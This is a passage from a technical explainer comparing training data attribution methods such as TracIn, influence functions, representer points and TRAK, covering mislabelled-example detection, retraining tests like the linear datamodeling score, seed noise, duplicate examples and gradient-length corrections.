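Garima and colleagues used a harder version of the test. They first trained a ResNet-56 network on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. For 10 per cent of the training images, they then replaced the label with the wrong class that this network had scored highest. These errors are more plausible than random ones, such as a cat labelled as a truck. Training on the altered data lowered the test accuracy from 93.4 to 87.0 per cent.

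TracInCP found more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels in the first 20 per cent of its ranking. Influence functions and representer points each found less than 50 per cent in the same share of theirs. Correcting labels in TracInCP's order also improved test accuracy more than using either of the other orders, whatever share of the ranking was checked. All three methods used only the last layer, and Garima and colleagues inverted its Hessian directly, so a poor approximation of the inverse cannot explain the result.

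A more likely explanation is that the network had already learned the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was 99.6 per cent, so it misclassified only about 200 of the 50,000 training images. Since 5,000 images had wrong labels, the network must have learned at least about 4,800 wrong labels. The final model therefore had small residuals for most images, whether their labels were right or wrong, and both influence functions and representer points rely on those residuals.

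TracIn also used eight earlier checkpoints. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the predicted probability p of the given label is 0.9 for a correctly labelled image and 0.05 for a mislabelled one. The values of (1 − p)² are then 0.01 and 0.90. If both probabilities reach 0.999 by the end of training, both values are 0.000001. The final checkpoint alone would not distinguish the images, but it adds almost nothing to the sum, so the mislabelled image's score is still about 90 times as high.

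TracIn thus differed from influence functions in two ways, because it used nine checkpoints instead of one and did not use the Hessian. Representer points, which use neither the Hessian nor earlier checkpoints, also did badly, so dropping the Hessian was not enough to do well.

### The MNIST results

Garima and colleagues repeated the test on MNIST, applying TracIn and influence functions to all the layers. TracIn again found more wrong labels than the other two methods. The version of TracIn that follows every training step did slightly better than the one that uses checkpoints.

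Influence functions leave out early residuals, but that is a less convincing explanation here because many of the wrong labels probably still had a high loss at the end of training. The network reached 89.94 per cent accuracy on a training set with 10 per cent wrong labels, about what it would score by learning every right label and no wrong one. The problem for influence functions may have been the inverse Hessian, which Garima and colleagues had to approximate by random projection. They report that the calculation sometimes failed to converge and that the scores were noisy.

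Other MNIST tests show a smaller gap or good results for influence functions:

- *f-INE* (2025), which proposes a way to estimate influence despite the randomness of training, used 20 per cent wrong labels. Its own method found about as many of them as TracIn did, and on average 3.83 per cent more than influence functions and 13.85 per cent more than TRAK.
- *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) found over 90 per cent of the wrong labels, with less than 1 per cent false positives. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the scores separated right from wrong labels less clearly.

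### Separating the checkpoints from the Hessian

In *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) ran a test that changes one factor at a time. They trained a convolutional network with 800,000 parameters on a tenth of MNIST, with random wrong labels on 20 per cent of the training images. They ranked the images by self-influence in three ways: influence functions computed by LiSSA, TracIn on the last checkpoint, and TracIn on ten checkpoints.

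The table shows average precision. For each wrong label in the list, this measure takes the percentage of examples up to and including it that have wrong labels, then averages these percentages. A perfect list scores 100 and a random one about 20.

| Training | Influence functions, last checkpoint | TracIn, last checkpoint | TracIn, ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs, no penalty | 95.0 | 94.0 | 98.7 |
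| 100 epochs, no penalty | 43.6 | 39.9 | 72.1 |
| 100 epochs, L2 penalty | 87.3 | 97.9 | 99.0 |

The first two columns of scores differ only in whether the method uses the Hessian, which raised scores slightly without a penalty but lowered them by more than ten points with one. The last two columns differ only in the number of checkpoints. Using more checkpoints helped every time, and by far the most (32 points) when the network had trained long enough to overfit. This supports the explanation for the CIFAR-10 result that earlier checkpoints matter most when the final model has learned the wrong labels.

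The test of the Hessian is weaker than it appears because these LiSSA runs used only ten steps, which brings their scores closer to TracIn's. A run with 100 steps on a tenth of the parameters scored 94.8 after 10 epochs of training, so more steps made little difference there. The ten-step run took 4,900 seconds, while TracIn with ten checkpoints took 42 seconds.

Schioppa and colleagues also trained a network with about 3,000 parameters, small enough to compute its Hessian exactly. They found more wrong labels with Arnoldi iteration than with the exact inverse. Arnoldi iteration finds the directions in which the objective curves most and inverts the Hessian only along those. Schioppa and colleagues think the exact inverse did worse because some of the Hessian's eigenvalues were close to zero. Dividing by a curvature close to zero gives a flat direction a very large weight, and any error in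 the estimated curvature then has a large effect on the score.

"Scaling Up Influence Functions" compared Arnoldi iteration on larger models with random projection of the gradients at the final checkpoint, which leaves out the Hessian. The comparison used AUC, the probability (here in per cent) that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one. On an image transformer with 300 million parameters, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the two methods were within half a point of each other. On a translation model, where the wrong "labels" were translations shuffled between sentences, Arnoldi iteration reached 93.8 and random projection 85.2. But the methods also keep different directions of the gradient, so the gap doesn't show how much the inverse Hessian alone contributed.

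### A study in which earlier checkpoints hurt

Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, reached the opposite conclusion about checkpoints. They trained ResNet-34 on three image datasets with real labelling errors: CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which pair the CIFAR images with labels from human annotators, and Animal-10N. For each method, they removed the 5 per cent of training examples that scored as most harmful and retrained the network.

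Their experiment includes all four combinations of the two factors. To combine curvature with checkpoints, they used SOURCE, a method by Bae, Lin and colleagues that applies EK-FAC to several stretches of training. The table gives the test accuracy after retraining, averaged over five settings (three versions of the CIFAR-10N labels and one version of each of the other two collections). When no examples were removed, the average accuracy was 80.90 per cent.

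| Method | Last checkpoint only | Several checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient products, no Hessian | 82.27 | 80.07 |
| EK-FAC | 81.26 | 81.06 |

Without the Hessian, adding checkpoints lowered accuracy in all five settings, and average accuracy was worse than with all the data kept. With EK-FAC, adding checkpoints raised accuracy in two settings and lowered it in three, with little difference on average.

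These results don't contradict those on MNIST, because Yang and colleagues scored each training example by its influence on the loss of a separate validation set instead of on its own loss. Such scores can be positive at one checkpoint and negative at another, and they suggest that summing across checkpoints cancels useful information. Self-influence can't cancel in this way because each checkpoint adds a squared length, which is never negative. In the three-point example, A's TracIn product with the test example was 84 at the start and −7 at the solution, but its product with itself was 90 and then 10.

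Test accuracy after retraining is an indirect measure of how many wrong labels a method found. In the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, 40 per cent of the labels are wrong. Even if every removed example had a wrong label, 37 per cent of the remaining labels would still be wrong. Removing an unusual but correctly labelled image can also affect accuracy.

The same study tested self-influence at the last checkpoint, with and without the Hessian, using LiSSA to estimate the inverse. With ResNet-34, the average accuracy was 82.45 per cent without the Hessian and 82.22 per cent with it. With a vision transformer, it was 69.36 per cent without the Hessian and 69.66 per cent with it. These tests therefore showed no clear benefit from computing the inverse to find harmful training examples.

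### Training loss as a baseline

If TracIn's advantage comes from early checkpoints, the training loss at an early checkpoint should work nearly as well. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preliminary paper, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. They fine-tuned two image networks for 40 epochs on several datasets with wrong labels and kept the models from epochs 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40. By epoch 40, the networks predicted 99 to 100 per cent of the wrong labels.

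On the noisiest labels of CIFAR-10N, the final model's loss, gradient length and self-influence all separated right from wrong labels with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.76 (0.5 is chance). Gradient length and self-influence must give identical rankings, because self-influence at one checkpoint is the squared gradient length times a constant. The AUC of TracIn over all five checkpoints fell only to 0.84 when 60 per cent of the labels were random errors. The loss at epoch 2 did almost as well as TracIn.

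*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* argues that self-influence is a better-grounded measure than the size of the loss because it takes into account how the model fits an example relative to the rest of the data. Li and colleagues measured no such practical advantage for a finished network. The loss at an early checkpoint is a good first method to try for finding wrong labels, and it requires no gradients.

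Someone who has only the finished model can still use its gradients, but should look at their pattern instead of their length. Li and colleagues divide the absolute values of a gradient's entries by their sum, which removes the gradient's size. They call the result the gradient allocation and compare it with the average allocation of each class. Then they relabel the example as the closest other class and recompute its allocation. If the example fits that class better than it fitted its own, they flag the original label as wrong.

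This works because learning a wrong label shrinks the gradient but leaves much of its pattern intact. A cat image labelled "dog" still activates the parts of the network that respond to cats. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the allocation reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 using only the final model, which therefore still contained information about wrong labels that its loss and self-influence no longer showed. The flags covered 72 per cent of the wrong labels in one network and 61 per cent in the other, and at least 97 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong.

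### Why the test says little about other predictions

Ranking training examples by their loss can work very well for finding wrong labels. But the ranking is the same for every test example, so it gives no information about which training examples a particular prediction depends on.

Self-influence barely tests the similarity term that distinguishes the methods, because it uses only each training example's similarity to itself. If all the feature vectors had length 1, for instance, f·f would be 1 for every example, and TracIn's self-influence in the last layer would depend only on the residuals. For any other test example, the similarity fᵢ·fₜ would still vary across the training examples and could completely change their ranking.

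Schioppa and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other uses of influence scores, such as tracing biases in the data. The curvature seemed unnecessary for finding wrong labels with their image transformer, but they cite Koh and Liang's finding that it can matter when ranking training examples for a particular prediction.

High scores for wrong labels can even make a single prediction harder to explain, because the same high-loss examples rank highest for many unrelated test examples. For this reason, Garima and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from the rankings when they used TracIn to explain predictions on encyclopedia articles and ImageNet photographs.

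## Tests that retrain the model

To test whether a method finds the examples a prediction depends on, researchers change the training data, train the model again and measure how the prediction changes. They can delete the examples the method ranks highest, train on many random subsets, or continue training the finished model without one example. TracIn does well in some of these tests and badly in others, partly because the tests measure different effects.

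### Deleting the top-ranked examples

The deletion test has five steps:

1. Choose a test example and rank the training examples for it.
2. Remove the k examples at the top of the ranking.
3. Train a new network on the rest.
4. Measure how far the output on the test example has moved.
5. Repeat for several values of k, several test examples and several random seeds, and average the results.

The test removes a group of training examples, retrains the model, and treats the change in output as the group's true effect. A single retraining can't separate the effect of the deletion from random differences between seeds. Averaging over several retrainings helps, but it requires many trainings, because each method removes different training examples for each test example and needs its own retrained networks.

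Tsai and colleagues ran this test on two image datasets and two text datasets (toxic comments and news articles). They reduced each dataset to two classes with about 6,000 training examples per class and trained small convolutional networks. For each test example, they removed up to 10 per cent of the training data, starting with the examples that a method ranked as lowering the output most. If the ranking is good, removing these examples should raise the output. They averaged the results over 500 combinations of network and test example for each image dataset and 2,000 for each text dataset. With five deletion sizes, each method required 2,500 retrainings per image dataset and 10,000 per text dataset.

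| Dataset | TracInCP | Influence functions | Representer points | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.20 | 2.56 | 2.51 | −0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.84 | 3.02 | 1.65 | 0.14 |
| Toxic comments | 1.59 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| News articles | 2.18 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.19 |

TracInCP clearly beat influence functions on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-10 their averages were too close to rank, since each has a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.2. Representer points did not come first on any dataset. The comparison is less fair for the text results, because TracInCP used all the layers while influence functions and representer points used only the last.

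Tsai and colleagues also varied the training term and the similarity separately, which shows where TracIn's advantage comes from. In the next table, the similarity uses gradients from all layers of the finished network, and the training term is either the residual at the end of training or a sum of residuals over the whole run.

| Residuals | Similarity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | Plain gradient product | 2.41 | 2.81 |
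| End of training | With inverse Hessian | 2.56 | 3.02 |
| Summed over training | Plain gradient product | 3.52 | 3.26 |
| Summed over training | With inverse Hessian | 3.66 | 3.46 |

Summing the residuals raised the result by 1.1 on MNIST and by about 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Including the inverse Hessian raised it by only 0.15 and 0.2, which is within the margin of error. As in the tests on wrong labels, information from earlier in training mattered more than curvature. In a last-layer version of the same comparison on the text datasets, including the inverse Hessian made the results worse. With summed residuals, the plain feature product scored 1.34 on toxic comments and 2.14 on news articles, while the product through the inverse Hessian scored 0.42 and 0.92.

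Tsai and colleagues saw a similar benefit from checkpoints in recommender systems. For matrix factorisation, which predicts a rating from one vector per user and one per film, TracIn's formula differs from that of their representer values only in that it sums over checkpoints, and TracIn did much better. On a neural recommender called YoutubeNet, however, TracIn generally did worse.

The random baseline in these deletion tests is too easy to beat. With two classes, the examples that lower the output for the first class mostly belong to the second. Removing the top 1,200 of 12,000 ranked examples could therefore remove a fifth of the second class, which would shift the network's predictions towards the first class for every test example. Random removal takes about equally from both classes, so it doesn't cause this shift. A better baseline would remove random examples from the second class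 only. Without it, the results show which methods did better than others, but not how well any of them identified the examples that affected an individual prediction.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* introduced, tests the scores of all the training examples instead of only the top of the ranking. It works as follows:

1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, usually half of it each time.
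2. Train networks on each subset with several random seeds, and average their outputs on the test example.
3. For the method under test, add up the scores of the training examples in each subset. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the outputs.
5. Average the correlations over many test examples.

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its predictions are no better than chance. The test compares the predictions with the average output of networks trained from the usual starting point on each subset. The same networks work for every method and every test example, so the LDS makes better use of retraining than the deletion test. According to *TRAK*, 100 to 500 trained models are enough for a stable average.

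The three-point model is small enough to show the calculation, since its training set has only three subsets of two points. For each subset, the table gives the model's output on the test example after retraining, with the remaining losses still multiplied by 1/3, and the sum of each method's scores over the subset. The TracInCP scores use the two checkpoints, at the start and at the solution.

| Subset | Output after retraining | Influence scores | Representer values | TracInCP scores |
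|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.80 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 16.7 |
| A, C | 2.24 | 0.81 | −0.33 | 12.3 |
| B, C | 3.86 | 3.05 | 5.33 | 13.6 |
| **LDS** | | **1.0** | **0.5** | **−0.5** |

Influence functions rank the subsets correctly, while representer values swap the first two. TracInCP ranks A first, even though A has the lowest output, because it gives A a high score for having helped at the start of training.

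(The test output stays below its label of 4 in every row, so a higher output also means a lower loss, and the same order is right for all three methods.)

The LDS depends on how much data the subsets leave out. With one point per subset, the outputs are 1.62 for A, 1.54 for B and 1.43 for C, and the LDS is −1 for influence functions, −0.5 for representer values and 0.5 for TracInCP. Training on A alone raises the prediction from zero, whereas A lowers the prediction only when B and C are also in the training set. Influence scores describe small changes to the full dataset, but these subsets remove two thirds of it. Using only three points exaggerates the problem, but every LDS relies on the assumption that the effect of a group is the sum of the effects of its members. An LDS from subsets of half the data is therefore not directly comparable with one from subsets of 90 per cent.

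The score also doesn't measure scale, since doubling every prediction leaves the ranks unchanged. And because the score covers the whole training set, a method can have a good LDS and still get the ten strongest proponents wrong.

### How random seeds lower the score

The outputs in step 2 are averages over a few seeds, so they contain noise that no method can predict. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse work out how much this lowers the LDS. Let λ be the variance of the output between seeds divided by its variance between subsets. With R seeds per subset, the measured correlation is the true correlation divided by

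√(1 + λ/R).

This holds exactly for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and approximately for the rank correlation. They estimated λ for three pairs of model and dataset, training thousands of networks on random halves of the data:

- ResNet-9, an image network, on CIFAR-10;
- BERT on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question;
- the small version of GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia text.

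Putting their estimates into the formula gives the highest score that a perfect method could expect.

| Dataset | λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Tests commonly retrain the model with five seeds. At that number, noise from retraining limits even a perfect method to a score of 0.77 on CIFAR-10 but hardly lowers scores on QNLI, probably because the image network starts from random parameters while the two language models start from pretrained ones. A score of 0.4 on CIFAR-10 may therefore reflect a better method than a score of 0.45 on QNLI. Within one dataset, the noise lowers all methods' scores by roughly the same proportion, so it rarely changes which method scores highest, but it makes small gaps harder to detect.

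The attribution scores also contain noise, because they depend on one trained network and sometimes on a random projection. Averaging scores over several networks reduces this noise and raises the LDS, just as using more seeds does. A comparison is fair only if every method uses the same number of networks. Published results often compare methods that use different numbers, which gives a method that averages over 20 networks an advantage over one that uses a single finished model.

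Using few subsets adds another error, which lowers the expected rank correlation. For a true score of 0.5, Vary and colleagues' formula implies a measured score of about 0.41 with four subsets and 0.495 with 100. They can correct for this error, and on CIFAR-10 the corrected score from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected score from 96. By also estimating the seed noise, they reproduced the usual five-seed score with between a fifth and a half of the retrainings.

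### What LDS comparisons have found

Two newer methods, TRAK and SOURCE, appear in most of these comparisons. TRAK treats the network as a logistic regression whose features are the gradients of the network's output, compressed by random projection. It estimates the effect of removing one example with a standard formula for logistic regression, and averages the results over several separately trained networks. SOURCE, by Bae, Lin and colleagues, divides the training run into a few stretches and calculates how much of an example's effect lasts until the end. Unlike TracIn, it accounts for later training undoing an example's effect, and unlike influence functions, it doesn't assume that training has converged.

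*TRAK* found that its method predicted retrained outputs significantly better than TracIn and several versions of influence functions, at similar speed, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9 and on QNLI with BERT. On both tasks, the method was nearly as predictive as datamodels, which need many thousands of trained networks. *dattri* later ran a wider comparison, one of the few to include representer points. It summarises the results in three grades, relative to random scores.

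| Method | LDS, logistic regression | LDS, neural networks | Leave-one-out, logistic regression | Leave-one-out, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (LiSSA) | Much better | Better | Much better | Similar |
| TracInCP | Better | Better | Better | Similar |
| Representer points | Better | Similar | Better | Similar |
| TRAK | Much better | Much better | Much better | Similar |

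For neural networks, representer points did no better than random scores at predicting the output of a retrained model. This result is consistent with the theorem behind them, but it is a good reason not to read a representer ranking as a list of examples whose removal would change the prediction. Influence functions and TracIn both did better than random on neural networks, but the three grades are too coarse to show which was better. Influence functions clearly beat TracIn on logistic regression, where their assumptions hold.

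Influence functions with an exactly inverted Hessian also did no better than random on neural networks, although those that approximated the inverse with LiSSA did better than random. The exact inverse probably failed because some curvatures were close to zero, as in the test on wrong labels, where Schioppa and colleagues found it worse than an approximation.

Vary and colleagues aimed to reduce the computation needed to measure the LDS. They tested TRAK and EK-FAC on every dataset, but TracIn only on QNLI and WikiText-2, and SOURCE only on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, which they used in a further test. Their experiments therefore don't compare TracIn directly with SOURCE. The paper shows TracIn's scores only in graphs, but it reports that EK-FAC's LDS on WikiText-2 averaged 0.464 over ten fine-tuned GPT-2 models, close to the 0.468 previously reported for the same setup.

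The details of their TracIn runs affect how much a gap between the methods can show:

- On QNLI, they averaged TracIn over 20 training runs with five checkpoints each and compressed the gradients of all parameters to 1,024 numbers. EK-FAC used the uncompressed gradients of the layers that it supports. A gap could therefore come from the compression.
- On WikiText-2, both methods used the same ten training runs and the same 48 layers, and TracIn kept 16,384 numbers per checkpoint, so the comparison is fairer. But they trained GPT-2 with AdamW, a variant of Adam, whose steps do not follow the plain gradients that TracIn multiplies.

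*Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) isolates the effect of curvature more directly. The tool of the same name records compressed gradients during training and can compare them with or without a K-FAC correction for curvature. On a small transformer trained from scratch, the plain gradient products had an LDS of 0.586, and the corrected ones 0.641. LogIX, an existing tool, improved by a similar amount, from 0.588 to 0.633. Plain products thus reached more than 90 per cent of the best score. The results varied by 0.07 to 0.08 between the five models tested, but Nautival treats the improvement as clear because both versions ran on the same models.

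Nautival also tried a larger pretrained model, Pythia-160M, which he fine-tuned with low-rank adapters (small trainable matrices added to a frozen network) to judge the sentiment of film reviews. No method had an LDS above about 0.07, and the differences between methods were smaller than the noise. His explanation is that a pretrained model already has most of the features it needs, so its predictions hardly depend on any one fine-tuning example. This can't be true of all fine-tuning, since the QNLI model of Vary and colleagues had the lowest noise of their three models. They trained all of BERT's parameters for 20 epochs, so the data could change the model more. A useful check before comparing methods on a new task is whether the choice of subset changes the output more than the choice of seed does.

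### Further training from the finished model

Often the only thing available is a finished model, for example one downloaded from a public website. The original training run can't be repeated, so the question of what each example contributed to it has no practical test. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose measuring how sensitive the model is to each example now:

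1. Start from the finished parameters and continue training on all the data.
2. Start again from the same parameters and continue training without one example.
3. Subtract the first output on the test example from the second. This removes the change that further training would have caused anyway, which matters because most networks have not converged.
4. Repeat with different random orders of the data and average the differences.
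5. Do the same for other training examples, and compare the resulting list of effects with the attribution scores.

The ground truth here is an example's average effect on the next stretch of training. Every run starts from the same parameters, so initialisation adds no noise, but the order of the examples does. Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 seeds and found that most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20. They also reduced the noise by subtracting a small share of the omitted example's loss from every batch, so that the effect didn't depend on which batch the example would have been in.

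The tests covered four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a sentiment task for BERT, leaving out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time. The scores were compared with the measured effects using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

Plain gradient products at the finished model, which are TracIn with only the last checkpoint, had among the highest similarities at first, but these fell as training continued, at a rate that depended on the dataset. The similarities for influence functions computed by LiSSA or conjugate gradients (another iterative method) held steady or improved, but they never reached the gradient products' initial level within the amount of training tested.

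The first half of this result fits the training-time formula. In the three-point model, the cosine similarities with the effect of slightly changing a weight are as follows.

| Further steps of size 0.1 | Gradient products | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| No limit | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Influence functions end up exactly right in this model, but they didn't in the networks. One likely reason is that a network's curvature changes as the parameters move, so the Hessian of the finished model no longer describes the later steps. Errors in the approximate inverse and the choice of damping may also contribute. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on What Influence Functions Do*, a 2023 paper by Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, describes a more basic limit. According to Wei and colleagues' summary, the parameters of two runs drift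 apart as training continues, which limits how long either TracIn or influence functions can predict the difference between the runs.

Every method did poorly on the larger models, used for CIFAR-10 and the sentiment task, where similarities were much lower than on tabular data. Wei and colleagues concede that one could say the scores there do not resemble the effects of further training at all. EK-FAC did at least as well as LiSSA on these two tasks and one tabular dataset, but worse on the other three tabular datasets. TRAK, with only one model to work from, did badly throughout. DataInf, which simplifies the inverse Hessian by exchanging the order of averaging and inverting, behaved almost exactly like the plain gradient products, with a similarity usually above 0.95, so including a Hessian in the formula does not guarantee that it affects the scores much.

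Wei and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including those that introduced TRAK and SOURCE, generally found methods based on influence functions stronger than first-order ones. They give two reasons why their own results differ: the LDS measures retraining from the beginning, not a continuation of training, and TRAK could average over many models in the earlier tests. So there is good reason to use gradient products to predict how a short round of further training would change a model, but the evidence favours methods that take curvature into account for predicting the result of a full retraining.

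### Influence functions and leave-one-out retraining

Influence functions often fail the test of leave-one-out retraining, which seems the natural one for them because their derivation starts from the removal of one example. According to Wei and colleagues, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, by Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), found that the scores predict an example's effect less well in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained without weight decay. To save time, Basu and colleagues measured the true effects by continuing to train the existing model instead of retraining from scratch. They didn't average over several runs or correct for the change that further training causes on its own, so some of the apparent failure may be noise in the measured effects.

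In 2022 Bae and colleagues defended the scores as answers to a different question, but not as predictions of what retraining would produce.

Later work attributes more of the problem to the test itself. In *A Bayesian Approach to Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) retrained networks from scratch and found that most attribution scores vary a great deal with the initial parameters and batch composition. They recommend reporting a distribution of scores for each training example, or at least its variance. In the *dattri* comparison, no method predicted leave-one-out results for neural networks better than chance, although TRAK predicted the results for random subsets much better than chance.

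The size of the effects can explain this contrast. If the effects of the training examples add up, leaving out a random half of n examples changes the output by about √n/2 times the typical effect of one example, which is 112 times for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Vary and colleagues found that the variance between seeds on that dataset was 3.43 times the variance between subsets, so the seed variance is about 43,000 times the square of one typical effect. Reducing the noise to the size of one typical effect would take about 43,000 trainings. An example with ten times the typical effect would still need about 430.

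These figures are rough, but they show why a failed leave-one-out test is weak evidence against a method unless the model was retrained a very large number of times or the examples were unusually influential. Tests on groups of examples give better evidence of how fragile influence functions are, and their results are less discouraging. Influence functions predict the effect of random subsets better than chance, though not as well as TRAK in the comparisons that include both.

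TRAK's success also shows that a method doesn't need accurate individual scores to do well. Tong and colleagues showed that its scores can be much too large or too small and still separate the examples that matter from those that don't, which is almost all a high rank correlation requires.

### Near copies and the choice of test

Another objection is that leave-one-out retraining would be the wrong standard even without noise. If a dataset contains two nearly identical examples, removing either one changes little, because the model still learns the same thing from the other. Each then appears unimportant, although the model may depend heavily on the pair.

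Removing one example and retraining can understate its influence when the training set contains a duplicate. With a second copy of C added, the three-point model predicts 3.46 for the test example. Removing one copy lowers the prediction by 0.46, while removing both lowers it by 1.66, much more than twice as far. TracIn avoids this problem at the first checkpoint, where the model has not yet learned from either copy, so each has the same gradient product that C had alone, 40. At later checkpoints, each copy scores lower than it would without the other, because the two together have already reduced the residual.

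Garima and colleagues distinguish imitating the removal of an example from explaining how the loss changed over training, which is TracIn's purpose. In this case, TracIn credits both copies because both took part in the training, even though either could have taught the same thing. On this view, a low score in a removal test is not evidence against TracIn, because TracIn is not meant to predict the effect of removal.

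Tests on groups answer part of the objection while still using removal as the standard. In a random half of the data, both copies are missing about a quarter of the time, so their joint effect shows up in the outputs. If A and B stay in the training set, the average effect of including one copy of C is 0.83, half of the 1.66 for the pair. A method needs scores close to this to predict the outputs well, so it must give credit to examples that have a copy to get a high LDS. But this credit disappears as the number of copies grows. With ten copies, all of them are missing from only about one subset in a thousand, so the effect of removing them all hardly changes the LDS. The deletion test handles this case better, provided that the method ranks the copies together and the test removes enough examples to include them all.

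Removal also matches how people often use these rankings, which is to decide what data to leave out, for example when someone asks for their data to be deleted or when a dataset contains harmful text. If nine other copies of a document would remain, removing one has almost no effect on the model, so a high score would be misleading. A score near zero would be just as misleading to someone who wants to know where the model learned a fact. They need the whole group of copies, which they can find by searching for duplicates before computing scores. They can then score and remove each group as if it were a single example.

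## Correcting for large gradients and choosing layers

A ranking may explain little about a prediction, even when removing the top-ranked examples would change it, because the same few training examples can rank first for many unrelated test examples. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured this in *RelatIF* on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. For each of 10,000 test images, they listed the five strongest proponents by influence score. The resulting 50,000 entries included only 4,869 different training images. The network gave these images a mean probability of 0.511, so it was unsure or wrong about many of them.

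### Why one long gradient tops every list

Influence functions and TracIn both multiply a training gradient by a test gradient. A dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For a given test example, the length of the test gradient doesn't affect the ranking, but the lengths of the training gradients do, and these can differ by several orders of magnitude. A training gradient 100 times as long as another can get the higher score with a cosine of just over 0.01, even if the shorter one points in exactly the same direction as the test gradient.

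The table shows four training gradients and their scores on two test gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The test gradients are at right angles, so a small gradient step on one test example barely changes the loss on the other.

| Training gradient | Length | Product with (1, 0) | Product with (0, 1) | Cosine with (1, 0) | Cosine with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
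| Q = (6, 8) | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| R = (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| S = (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

P and Q have the same direction, but Q is ten times as long and gets ten times the score on every test example. Q ranks first for both test examples, even though R matches one test gradient exactly and S matches the other. With cosine similarity, R and S each rank first for the test example whose gradient they match, and P and Q get equal scores.

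In the last layer, the length of a gradient is the size of the residual times the length of the feature vector, so the longest gradients usually belong to outliers and wrongly labelled examples. Representer values also tend to be largest for these examples. Barshan and colleagues accept that a list of such examples can help someone debug a model. But it is a poor explanation for a user who wants to know what a particular prediction is based on.

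### Dividing out the length

The simplest way to correct for large gradients is to rank training examples by the cosine, gₜ·gᵢ / (‖gₜ‖‖gᵢ‖), where gₜ and gᵢ are the test and training gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues use the cosine of compressed gradients at the final checkpoint as their Hessian-free score, and suggest it may be less naive than it looks.

Hammoudeh and Lowd extend this to several checkpoints. Their renormalised TracInCP score replaces every gradient with a vector of length 1 in the same direction:

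Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇L(t, cᵢ), ∇L(z, cᵢ)).

This also stops the early checkpoints from dominating the sum just because gradients are longer at the start of training. In the three-point example, A's cosine with the test gradient is 0.99 at the start and −0.99 at the solution, so with equal learning rates its score is zero. The ranking changes from B, A, C to B, C, A. For influence functions, Hammoudeh and Lowd divide the score by the length of the training gradient, ‖gᵢ‖.

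Barshan and colleagues start from a different question: if we may move the parameters only a small distance δ, which training example should we reweight to change the test loss most? Giving example i extra weight ε moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹gᵢ. The largest weight allowed is therefore δ/‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖, and the change in test loss is that weight times the influence score. This gives

θ-relative influence = gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖.

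A second version limits the change in the model's predictions instead of its parameters. It restricts the expected squared change in loss, averaged over labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. The same argument then gives

ℓ-relative influence = gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / √(gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ),

so the divisor is the square root of the example's self-influence. (Barshan and colleagues derive this version with the Fisher information matrix, a close relative of the Hessian for models that output probabilities.)

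For the three-point example at the solution, the scores are as follows.

| Point | Influence score | Renormalised | θ-relative | ℓ-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.19 | −0.38 | −2.19 | −0.94 |
| B | 1.05 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| C | 2.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The signed order is C, B, A in every column. By absolute size, each correction moves A from second place to first, even though A has the smallest residual.

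### What the corrected scores give up

Corrected scores are worse at predicting how much an example matters to the model. In the three-point example, A has the largest corrected score, but removing it changes the test loss least. Barshan and colleagues found the same trade-off in a logistic regression on MNIST. For each of 100 test images, they removed the strongest proponent and retrained. When they chose it by influence score, the parameters moved by 0.039 on average and the training loss changed by 0.879 (root mean square). When they chose it by relative influence, both changes were about a tenth as large.

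Cosine similarity discards the most information. For a last layer with one output, the cosine of two gradients equals the cosine of the two feature vectors, with its sign flipped if the residuals have opposite signs. An example that the model has learned almost perfectly, with a residual of 0.0001, then counts as much as one with a residual of 3. If the gradient is close to zero, its direction may be mostly rounding error.

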